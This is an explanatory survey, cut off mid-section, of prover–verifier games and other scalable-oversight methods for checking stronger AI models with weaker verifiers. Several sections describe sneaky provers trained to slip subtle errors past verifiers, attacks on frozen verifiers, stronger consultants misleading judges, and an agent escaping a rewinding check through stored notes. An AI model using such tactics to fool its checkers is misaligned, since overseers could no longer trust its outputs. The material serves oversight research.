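# Prover–verifier games: training strong AI models to give answers that weaker ones can check

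## The problem of overseeing a stronger system, and the game proposed for it

A prover–verifier game trains an AI model to give answers that a weaker model can check. The stronger model, the prover, produces an answer or a message supporting one, and the weaker model, the verifier, decides whether to accept it. The people running the game trust only the verifier. Anil, Zhang and colleagues proposed the idea and tried it on toy problems (*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, 2021). Kirchner, Chen and colleagues then applied it at OpenAI to language models that solve grade-school math problems (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). The method is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways people or weaker models can supervise more capable systems.

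The problem arises when a model gives its user an argument that the user could not have produced. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give multistep derivations and audits of long schedules as examples, and point out that reading such an argument does not by itself settle whether to accept its conclusion. Mathematicians faced many such arguments at once on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 712 papers of AI-generated results. In the Computational Complexity blog post *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported complaints that the papers were badly written, but added that people's own early drafts are often no clearer.

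Training on final answers does not help much here. A developer with an answer key can reward a model whenever its final answer matches the key. This raises accuracy, but the reward does not depend on the working. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model this way, its solutions grew longer, went through each problem several times by different routes, and became largely unintelligible, while the answers stayed correct. People checking such solutions under time pressure made nearly twice as many errors as they did on less heavily optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). An answer key also covers only questions that somebody has already answered. For other questions, the overseer must rely mostly on the working.

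### Proofs that a weak checker can trust

Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems need, have worked on how to deal with untrustworthy experts since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with an honest verifier that has little computing power. The prover may lie, and theorists ask which claims the verifier can still settle.

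A small puzzle shows how this can work. Suppose we want to know whether some of the numbers 14, 23, 37, 41, 58, 66 and 79 add up to exactly 150. Someone using brute force may have to try all 128 selections. If a prover sends the answer 14, 37, 41 and 58, the verifier can confirm it with three additions. With 60 numbers there are more than a billion billion selections, but checking an answer still takes at most 59 additions. Faster methods than brute force exist, but the best still need roughly 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps for *n* numbers, as Fortnow notes in a later Computational Complexity post, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

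Anil and colleagues take from this theory the two properties a good verifier must have. A verifier is *complete* if some prover can always get it to answer "yes" when the correct answer is "yes". In the puzzle, whenever a selection with the right total exists, a prover can send it and the verifier can confirm the sum. A verifier is *sound* if no prover can get it to answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no". If the puzzle's target were 149, no selection would work, so any list the prover sent would have the wrong total or contain a number that was not in the puzzle. A verifier needs both properties, since one that always answers "yes" is complete and one that always answers "no" is sound.

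The puzzle needs only one message. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares this kind of proof to one in a book, which the reader must check without asking questions. In an interactive proof, the verifier can ask questions, and it helps if the prover cannot predict them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an organizer tests the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by picking one of the schedule's *J* requirements at random and checking it against fixed records. A schedule with a conflict fails that check with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the prover replies. Soundness in such a protocol is probabilistic, and more checks make a wrong acceptance less likely.

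### The rules of the 2021 game

In a classical proof system, a person designs the verifier's checks. Anil and colleagues wanted two neural networks to find these checks by playing against each other. In their game, the prover sends a single message about a yes-or-no question, so the exchange is closer to a written proof than to a dialogue. The verifier reads the question and the message and assigns a probability *p* to "yes". Training rewards the verifier for assigning a high probability to the correct answer, and rewards the prover when the verifier assigns a high probability to "yes", whether or not that is the correct answer.

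These two rewards make the players cooperate when a claim is true and compete when it is false. Training lowers each player's loss. The prover's loss is always −log *p*, while the verifier's is −log *p* if the correct answer is "yes" and −log(1 − *p*) if it is "no". On a true claim the losses are therefore identical, and a message that makes the truth easier to confirm helps both players. On a false claim, anything that lowers one loss raises the other. At *p* = 0.9, for instance, each player's loss is about 0.11 if the claim is true. If it is false, the prover's loss is still 0.11 but the verifier's is 2.30.

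The competition over false claims gives messages their value. The prover can send a bare assurance that the answer is "yes" just as easily whether the claim is true or false, so the assurance carries no information and the verifier does best to ignore it. The useful messages are those the prover can supply only when the claim is true.

In one experiment by Anil and colleagues, the question was whether a 10-by-10 grid of colored squares contained a blue plus sign, and the verifier could process only part of the grid. The prover learned to send the location of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there and accept. When the grid had no blue plus, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier looked there and rejected it. Nobody had programmed the two networks to communicate in coordinates. By contrast, verifiers trained with purely cooperative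 provers were easy to deceive afterward. The result also depends on which player commits to a strategy first, so competition alone is not enough.

In the 2024 version, by Kirchner and colleagues, the verifier instead scores worked solutions to math problems, and one language model plays both a helpful prover and a sneaky one. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that it accepts. Completeness now also requires the helpful prover's answers to be correct. Soundness covers only provers of the same model class, not every possible prover, because the practical question is whether to trust a system of a certain size and training.

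### Other ways of using a judge

Several other methods also place a limited judge in front of a stronger model.

| Method | Who speaks | What the judge sees | Where the training signal comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | One model | Its answer, often beside alternatives | People's ratings, or a model trained to predict them |
| Critique | One model, then a critic | The answer and the critic's assessment | The judge's verdict on the answer |
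| Consultancy | One adviser, who may be arguing for a wrong answer | One side of the case | The judge's verdict, though researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline |
| Debate | Two models defending opposing answers | Both sides | The judge's choice of winner |
| Prover–verifier game, 2021 | One prover, always arguing for "yes" | The question and one message | Known correct answers for the verifier, the verifier's "yes" for the prover |
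| Prover–verifier game, 2024 | One prover in a helpful or a sneaky role | One solution at a time | Known correct answers for both, and the verifier's score for the prover |

The last column matters most because in human feedback, critique and debate, the judge's verdict alone determines what training treats as true, so the model learns from the judge's mistakes too. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) note in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, human feedback produces models that merely sound truthful. A prover–verifier game has the advantage of using known answers to correct the judge as well, but this limits the method to subjects where such answers exist, at least during training. OpenAI lists the need for known answers among the limits of the 2024 work.

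In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed compensating for a weak judge by adding an opponent. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. They supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who examines answers directly can settle the questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, like the number puzzle. If two debaters play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Anil and colleagues distinguish their game from debate. It has one debater rather than two, and they hoped to discover forms of proof, whereas Irving and colleagues expected the presence of an adversary to provide robustness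 in itself.

Michael and colleagues devised consultancy, in which one expert argues unopposed, as a worst case of human feedback, to measure what the opponent in a debate contributes. Their judges answered questions about stories they had not read, relying on experts who had read them and could reveal short quotations. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. These experts were people, many of them competitive debaters, and the difference disappeared when GPT-4 took their place. More worryingly, in a later experiment with language models, summarized in *Confirmation bias* (2025), stronger consultants got more agreement from judges and so made them less accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate worked better than consultancy when human judges assessed claims about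 COVID-19. Judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong often grew more confident after a consultancy, about twice as often as after a debate.

A single critic may provide most of the benefit of an opponent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared consultancy with a debate in which a critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. Weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping judges from endorsing wrong answers. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

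Kirchner and colleagues liken training in the prover–verifier game to single-turn debate, since the helpful and sneaky provers try to convince the same judge of different answers. But they find their setup closer to consultancy in that the judge never sees the two sides together. The comparison to consultancy seems right and points to a risk, because the verifier faces a lone adviser who may be arguing for a falsehood, and judges in that situation did worse as advisers grew stronger. With no opponent to point out the flaw, the verifier needs to have learned to find it from the sneaky solutions in its training.

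### When checking is not easier than producing

All these methods assume that it is easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, a premise that Kirchner and colleagues state explicitly. This is often true, but not always.

Some claims have no known short proof to check. A prover that finds a selection of numbers adding up to 150 can send that selection as proof, but mathematicians know of no general way to write a short proof that no selection from 60 numbers adds up to a given target.

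The verifier may also be too weak. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing budget, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. They suspect that the training cannot work when the verifier is too limited, although they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

Zhang and colleagues stress that a check can be easy for an algorithm but hard for a person. A person can easily compare two entries in a schedule, but a long proof may exceed a reader's attention, knowledge or time. Breaking the proof into small checks helps only up to a point, because each additional check gives the reader another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. They cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of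 individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Even a judge that can check an answer may not do so. In the two pairings where a critic brought no benefit, Elasky and colleagues found that judges verified far less once the critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. The critics in those pairings were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong, so it is hard to say how much harm the reduced checking did by itself.

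### Verifiers that need no training

A learned verifier is a neural network, and nobody can prove that it is sound. Language models used as judges are known to favor answers because of their position or length, and a prover could exploit such biases. The alternative is a fixed verifier, a program that someone has proved sound before training starts.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained Self-Proving Models against a verifier of this kind. The models had to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 30 and 42 it is 6, and the proof is a pair of multipliers, 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must therefore also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier only has to check this equation and confirm that 6 divides both numbers.

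A very small transformer, with 6.7 million parameters, learned to give the divisor and the multipliers together. After training on examples of accepted proofs, it proved 60.3% of its answers. Another 38.5% were correct but lacked a valid proof. When the training examples also included intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the divisor, the share of proved answers rose to 96.7%. Overall correctness was nearly the same with both methods (98.8% and 98.6%), so the extra steps taught the model to prove answers it could already compute. If the verifier accepts an answer, the user knows that this particular answer is correct, which an average score cannot guarantee.

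A handcrafted verifier requires someone to first write down exactly what counts as a proof. This is easy for greatest common divisors, but no such specification exists for a math solution in ordinary English, so Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier instead. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) makes the same distinction between its own learned verifiers and the handcrafted ones of Self-Proving Models.

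Proof assistants such as Lean are fixed verifiers for a very wide range of mathematics. They check every step of a proof written in a formal language. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and supplied a Lean proof. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be satisfied by setting each variable to true or false. It held that for some constant *c* > 0 every algorithm needs time 2<sup>*cn*</sup> on formulas with *n* variables. The refutation gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for every *c* > 0.

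Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what people take it to mean. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the formal statement expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker running-time bound that is still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis.

None of this makes the proof readable. Fortnow declared the hypothesis "toast" two days after the announcement without having verified the proof. A week earlier, in *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow had recalled spending many hours as a graduate student checking every step of a difficult manuscript, then being unable to explain the intuition when an adviser asked for it. In an account of the refutation, Fortnow advised readers who wanted to understand it to start with a paper by Ryan O'Donnell, one of two theorists who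 had already written simpler proofs, which do not achieve the best running time.

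## Which order of play makes the verifier reliable

The same rewards can produce a reliable verifier or a useless one, depending on which player commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues show this with the two players' losses, averaged over questions and messages:

*L*<sub>verifier</sub> = E[−log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)]

*L*<sub>prover</sub> = E[−log *p*(1 | *x*, *z*)]

Here *x* is the question, *z* is the prover's message, *y* is the correct answer (1 for "yes" and 0 for "no"), and *p* is the probability that the verifier assigns to an answer.

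The prover's strategy gives a message for every question, and the verifier's strategy gives a probability for every pair of question and message. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can lower its own loss by changing its strategy while the other player's stays the same. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy *w*, and the other, the follower, picks its best reply *r*(*w*). The leader chooses *w* to minimize its own loss at (*w*, *r*(*w*)), so it takes the follower's reaction into account, which a player in a Nash equilibrium does not.

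### Eight orders of play

The prover chooses a strategy, the verifier chooses a strategy, and the players learn the question. These three events can happen in six orders. The players can also choose at the same time, before or after they learn the question, which makes eight games.

| Order | Is a sound and complete protocol always an equilibrium? | Is an equilibrium always sound and complete? | Failure |
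|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both players together, question | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, question, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Question, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Question, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
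| Question, both players together | No | No | Trivial verifier |

In the four games with a trivial verifier, the verifier learns the question and its correct answer before choosing a rule. It can then choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that question. It gets zero loss without checking anything, but its rule is useless for the next question.

The coordination problem arises when both players choose their strategies at the same time. The prover gains nothing by sending informative messages to a verifier that ignores them, and the verifier gains nothing by reading messages that carry no information. Neither player can start a useful exchange alone, so it is a Nash equilibrium for the prover to send uninformative messages and the verifier to ignore them.

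The "flood-the-zone" failure occurs when the prover commits to a strategy first and the verifier adapts to it. Anil and colleagues named it after the media tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people cannot tell what is true.

### A game with three messages

Anil and colleagues illustrate the failure with a game small enough to solve by hand. The question is a single bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is "yes" if the bit is 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can either send the bit or always send the message 2. The verifier can accept only message 1, accept everything, accept nothing, or mix these three rules in any proportion. If the prover sends the bit and the verifier accepts only message 1, the protocol is sound and complete.

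Suppose the prover commits first and sends the bit. The verifier's best reply is to accept only message 1, which brings its loss to zero. The prover's loss, with logarithms to base 2, is ½(−log 0) + ½(−log 1), which is infinite. If the prover instead always sends 2, the verifier's best reply is to give "yes" a probability of ½, and the prover's loss is −log ½, or 1 bit. So the prover always sends 2, which gives the verifier no information.

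The result does not depend on the infinite loss. Suppose the prover could send hints, so that half its messages led the verifier to a probability of 0.9 and the other half to 0.1. Its average loss would be ½(0.15) + ½(3.32), or about 1.74 bits, which is still worse than 1 bit. A verifier that replies optimally gives "yes" an average probability of ½ whatever the prover does, because half the correct answers are "yes". Information from the prover only spreads the probabilities around that average, and the prover loses more from the low ones than it gains from the high ones because −log *p* climbs steeply as *p* approaches zero.

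Now suppose the verifier commits first, putting 98% of its weight on accepting only message 1 and 1% on each of the other two rules. Without these small weights, the prover's loss would be infinite whatever it sent. The verifier then gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 after message 1 and 0.01 after any other message. The prover can no longer change the verifier's response to message 2, and nothing it sends when the bit is 0 will make a "yes" likely. When the bit is 1, it can still make a "yes" likely by sending the proof. The prover's loss is therefore 3.33 bits if it sends the bit, compared with 6.64 if it always sends 2. When the prover sends the bit, the verifier's loss is about 0.01 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing.

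The general theorem rests on the same reasoning. If the verifier commits to an unsound or incomplete rule, it makes mistakes on some questions, so its loss is above zero. A sound and complete rule would bring that loss to zero, because the prover would respond with correct proofs. An unsound or incomplete rule therefore cannot be the verifier's best choice as leader.

### What the theorem takes for granted

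This argument works only if the verifier has a better rule to switch to. Anil and colleagues assume that at least one of the verifiers under consideration is sound and complete on every question. If the verifier's network is too small to check any proof, the theorem guarantees nothing. They expect the assumption to be easy to meet for problems with large search spaces, such as the number puzzle, but it is much harder to justify for arguments in ordinary English.

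The theorem also applies only to players that have reached the equilibrium, and Anil and colleagues warn that a system deployed before then could behave unexpectedly. They searched for Nash equilibria rather than verifier-leading ones, because working out how the follower will respond to each change in the leader takes a lot of computation. Every verifier-leading equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so this search can find a good one, but it can also end with a verifier that ignores the prover. To make that less likely, in some runs they updated the verifier several times for each prover update. In others, they first trained the prover briefly on the task so that its early messages would carry some information.

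They proved where gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, leads in one simple case. In the *binary erasure channel*, the prover can send 0 only when the bit is 0 and 1 only when the bit is 1, but it can send any of several blank messages in either case. When both players learn simultaneously, the prover ends up sending 1 whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier accepts only that message. The proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover and that a penalty keeps the verifier from becoming completely certain.

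Suppose the prover starts by sending a blank half the time, whatever the bit. Half the blanks then come from 1s, so the verifier gives "yes" a probability of about 0.5 after a blank and nearly 1 after message 1. The prover does better by sending message 1 more often when it can. Once it does so for 90% of the 1s, only a sixth of the blanks come from 1s. The verifier then lowers the probability of "yes" after a blank, so the prover gains even more by avoiding blanks when the bit is 1.

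If the prover leads, its training takes this loss of trust into account. Each honest message makes blanks less convincing, which hurts the prover more than the message helps it. So the prover ends up sending only blanks, as Anil and colleagues prove. When the verifier leads, they prove only that training converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium.

### Attacking a frozen verifier

A verifier can be accurate during training without checking anything, because it may have learned to recognize some quirk in the prover's messages that happens to accompany true claims. Anil and colleagues therefore froze each trained verifier and attacked it in two ways. They trained the prover further against it, and they used a powerful optimizer to adjust individual messages until the verifier was as likely as possible to accept them. For comparison, they also attacked verifiers trained with a fully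 cooperative prover.

On the binary erasure channel, with 16 possible messages, both kinds of verifier still accepted every true claim. Under both attacks, the paper reports a precision of 1.0 for the verifier from the game and 0.0 for the one from cooperative training. These numbers make sense as specificity, the share of false claims rejected, a term the paper also uses for these results. The 0.0 can't be precision in the usual sense, the share of "yes" verdicts that are correct, because half the claims were true and a verifier that accepted all of them would have a precision of at least 0.5. If the numbers are specificity, the cooperatively trained verifier accepted every false claim.

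The other experiment, FindThePlus, used the 10-by-10 grids with a hidden plus sign. The verifier from the game scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against optimized messages, while the cooperatively trained verifier again scored 0.0 on both. However, the game-trained verifier's performance fluctuated during training. Anil and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best against optimized messages, from the best of four runs with different random seeds. The result shows that training can produce a robust verifier, but not how often. A verifier that withstands both attacks may still accept a false proof that the optimizer failed to find.

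### What more rounds and more provers add

In the 2021 game, the verifier cannot ask questions. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard example of what this rules out. A prover claims that two graphs, which are networks of points and lines, are different even if we ignore the labels on the points. Nobody knows a general way to write a short proof of this. But a verifier can secretly pick one of the graphs, shuffle its labels, and ask the prover which graph it started from. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the graphs differ, but if they are the same, the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

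This verifier has a small chance of accepting a false claim, and the 2021 theorem does not allow for that. Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day make this their main criticism in *Neural Interactive Proofs*. If a verifier can never accept a false claim, a transcript of one successful conversation, including the verifier's random choices, is a complete proof, so the verifier can settle only problems in NP, however many questions it asks the prover. Hammond and Adam-Day also argue, with a four-question counterexample, that the theorem fails once the verifier may make errors. Soundness has to hold for every question, but the 2021 losses are averages, so a verifier that must err somewhere can lower its loss by doing well on common questions at the expense of rare ones.

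Hammond and Adam-Day's replacement, nip, allows many rounds and uses worst-case losses. The verifier minimizes the sum of its highest error rate on any true claim and its highest error rate on any false claim. A verifier that always says "yes" scores 0 + 1 = 1, and so does one that always says "no". A proof system is valid if the sum is below 1. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the valid systems are exactly the approximate equilibria of this game when the verifier leads. With one prover and many rounds, the verifier can in theory settle any problem in PSPACE. With two provers that cannot communicate during questioning, the verifier can cross-examine them separately, which extends this to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time.

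Finding these equilibria is difficult. In their conference slides for *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day say that training algorithms still need much improvement, and their experiments used simpler methods than their theory calls for. In one experiment, small networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were the same. Only the verifier in the one-prover, many-round protocol learned to do this well. It could pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other, which is impossible when the prover sends a single message. Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that the task suited this protocol.

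In a more realistic test on computer code, GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which decided whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically an edit of about seven characters. Every protocol, including the single-message one, did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The many-round protocols with one and two provers gained most, about 11%. Debate did less well because its verifier rejected too many correct programs. The debater arguing against a program needed to point to only one bug, while its opponent had to defend every line.

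The training method caused part of this ranking. It kept only the conversations in which the verifier had been right, which reinforced an early tendency to reject. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the correct ones during training, the verifier trained alone became much more accurate. Under every protocol, there were also fewer programs that the verifier always misjudged, and debate did particularly well. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence about which protocol is best.

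### Doing without a truthful debater

Many tasks include steps that nobody can write out as mathematics, such as a human judgment or a web search. Theorists model such a step as a query to an *oracle*, a black box that returns answers. The classical theorem that one prover can settle every problem in PSPACE does not hold for computations with an oracle, while the corresponding theorem for debate does. But Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two equally capable models, one of which is truthful.

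No efficient protocol with a single prover works for every oracle computation. If the result depends on each of a million human judgments, a verifier that skips any of them may miss the one that matters. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the truthful debater with an assumption about the task. One set of protocols requires the computation to be *robust*, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Another protocol requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial, whose structure lets the verifier use only one query. That protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

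Spot checks work well when the result is robust, meaning that it can change only if many of the oracle's answers change. If that takes more than 10% of the answers, a prover that claims a wrong result must have misreported more than 10% of them, and 44 random checks will miss every misreported answer less than 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that human judgments contain errors anyway, so a result that a few of them could overturn does not mean much. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. Assuming robustness is reasonable for an overall assessment, but less so for finding a bug, because a single bad line can make a program wrong.

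Spot checks also require the prover to fix all its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, achieve this through the verifier's ability to control the machine on which an AI model runs. The prover prepares a long encoded record of its work, and the verifier saves a snapshot of the prover's state. The verifier then asks for one entry at a time, restoring the snapshot before each request. The prover cannot adapt one answer to another because it has no memory of the earlier questions.

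This protocol also requires a robust computation, and the prover must have no storage that survives the rewinding, so an AI agent that could save notes to an outside file would break the guarantee. In a proof of concept, Guan and colleagues verified majority votes over as many as 67 million queries to an image classifier. The verifier needed about 76 queries at every size, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. At the larger sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as computing the result directly. The prover was an ordinary program, so the experiment measured how much computation the protocol takes but didn't test whether a language model could carry it out.

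Shu and colleagues tested language models as provers in Merlin-Bench, a set of 100 tasks with fixed verifiers. All the claims were true, so the benchmark measures only whether a model can get a true claim accepted. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 25 of the 36 tasks that needed a single message and 21 of the 40 that needed several rounds. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in about 20 of the single-message tasks and about 9 of the multi-round ones. The multi-round tasks involved different and sometimes harder problems, so the extra rounds may not explain the whole drop. Of the multi-round failures, 44% of Sol's and 58% of Terra's involved practical errors, such as mishandling the protocol or the tools.

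## Training language models against smaller verifiers

Kirchner and colleagues trained a language model as the verifier, instead of using a fixed one like those in Merlin-Bench. The model reads a math problem and a complete worked solution, then scores how likely the solution is to be correct. This score is the solution's *convincingness*.

The prompt determines whether the prover is helpful or sneaky. The helpful prompt contains instructions to write a detailed solution that explains every step. The sneaky prompt also contains instructions to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point it out, with a warning of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

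### The theorem behind the method

Let *v* be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, and let *q* be 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it does not. A correct solution fits the helpful role and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role. The verifier's loss is zero only if it gives 1 to every correct solution it sees and 0 to every incorrect one. The prover's reward *r*(*v*, *q*) must meet two conditions:

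- Any solution that fits the role earns more than any solution that does not: *r*(*v*<sub>1</sub>, 1) > *r*(*v*<sub>2</sub>, 0) for all scores.
- Among solutions that fit the role, a more convincing one earns more: *r*(*v*<sub>1</sub>, 1) > *r*(*v*<sub>2</sub>, 1) whenever *v*<sub>1</sub> > *v*<sub>2</sub>.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that under these conditions, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to a verifier-leading equilibrium. The proof follows the 2021 argument. An incorrect solution that scores above zero earns the sneaky prover more than one that scores zero, so the sneaky prover will submit one if it exists. A verifier that moves first will therefore give every incorrect solution a score of zero.

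Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object to the definition's completeness condition, which requires the helpful prover to get every problem right. But a model could fail some problems and still give checkable solutions to the others. Kim and Lee prove a similar theorem without this requirement.

Real training departs from the 2024 theorem in several ways. The theorem allows the prover to be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, so the sneaky prover finds every weakness. A language model samples its solutions at random and can represent only some of these mappings, and its training may miss a weakness. As in the 2021 work, training may also never reach an equilibrium. The verifier is trained on solutions from earlier provers and doesn't anticipate the prover's reply, so training usually reveals a weakness only after a prover has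 exploited it. Kirchner and colleagues therefore aim for approximate versions of both properties, with few false acceptances under a limited set of attacks.

### One round of training

The problems come from GSM, a collection of grade-school word problems with numerical answers, and from 100,000 similar problems that ChatGPT generated. Kirchner and colleagues randomly split all the problems into two halves, one for training the prover and one for the verifier. A program marks a solution as correct if its final answer matches the known one, even if the reasoning is faulty.

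The prover and verifier both belong to the GPT-4 family and start with light training on mathematical text. According to OpenAI, the prover had about a thousand times as much pretraining compute as the verifier.

Each round begins with the verifier. It learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, and its loss for a pair is

−log σ(*V*(correct) − *V*(incorrect)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>).

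*V* is the verifier's raw score, which can be any number. If the correct solution scores 1 and the incorrect one −1, the loss is about 0.13. If the scores are swapped, it is about 2.13. Since the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, a small penalty on large scores keeps them centered near zero.

In round 0, all the solutions come from the prover's starting version. In later rounds, solutions from earlier rounds' provers replace some of them. These replacements always include equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

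The verifier's weights then stay fixed while the prover trains by reinforcement learning. For each problem, the prover receives a random role and writes a batch of solutions. The verifier scores them, and an update to the prover's weights makes the solutions that earned the most reward more likely. A small penalty limits how far the prover drifts from its starting version.

Before the next round, both models return to their starting weights, and only the collection of solutions carries over. The verifier also gets the same amount of training every round. If later verifiers are harder to fool, the reason must be the solutions they trained on. According to OpenAI, an exploit that succeeds in one round becomes a training example in the next, so the prover has to find a different one.

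### Three ways to reward the prover

The main reward, *signed relative convincingness*, depends on a solution's score minus the average score in its batch. If the difference is positive, the prover gains that amount when the solution fits the prover's role and loses that amount when it does not. If the difference is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

Suppose the prover writes four solutions to one problem, with verifier scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. The table gives the reward in each role and the two alternatives that Kirchner and colleagues tried.

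| Solution | Score | Score minus average | Signed relative: helpful | Signed relative: sneaky | Correctness-gated: helpful | Correctness-gated: sneaky | Convincingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Incorrect | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Incorrect | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

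In the helpful role, the main reward gives −1 to the correct solution that scored 0, but only −0.5 to the incorrect one that scored 1. This breaks the theorem's first condition. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately prioritized convincingness over correctness, and found that this improved training.

The *correctness-gated* reward is closer to the theorem. A solution that fits the prover's role gets its verifier score, and any other solution gets −2, which in practice is lower than any score the verifier gives. But training with this reward went worse. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to succeed fell between rounds 1 and 3, and rose only from round 5.

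When the reward is convincingness alone, the prover is assigned no role and is trained only to raise the verifier's score. Each round continues until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers are correct, and the next verifier is trained on the solutions the prover wrote during that round. Over the rounds, verifiers generally became harder for these provers to fool, especially verifiers with between 0.3% and 1% of the prover's compute. Their resistance to provers trained with the other two rewards improved only sometimes.

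### How hard the trained verifiers were to fool

Under the main reward, the sneaky prover needed more training steps with each round before its incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Kim and Lee saw the same pattern over two rounds with much smaller open models, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 verifier.

The slowdown could also arise because the two roles share one set of weights, so training for one may interfere with the other. To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers only to attack, using each of the three rewards. These attackers also needed more steps to fool verifiers from later rounds. Within 8,000 steps, none of them fooled a verifier from any round after round 0 if it had a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained exploitable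 until round 4, both by attackers trained on the main reward and by those trained on convincingness alone.

In another test, each round's verifier scored equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from that round's helpful prover. The solution it scored highest was correct more often in later rounds. This improvement cannot come from the prover solving more problems, because half of the solutions were always correct.

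The flaws in the solutions that still fooled the verifier also became more isolated. Early in round 1, one high-scoring answer to a problem about lemonade sales was a rambling essay about the seller's motives and relatives. Late in round 3, a solution to a problem about painting an apartment was orderly throughout, except that it divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, which led to buying four gallons of paint instead of three. When Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate sneaky solutions piece by piece, the average rating rose over the rounds, but GPT-4 could still find the flaws and rated the worst piece very low.

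These tests measure how much training an attacker needs, which is a weaker property than soundness. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try the standard attacks on language models, such as searching directly for strings of text that raise the score.

### Learning the style instead of the errors

Most correct solutions in the verifier's training data come from the helpful prover, and most incorrect ones come from the sneaky prover. If their writing styles differ, the verifier can score well by recognizing which prover wrote a solution, without checking any arithmetic. It would then fail against a sneaky prover that copied the helpful prover's style.

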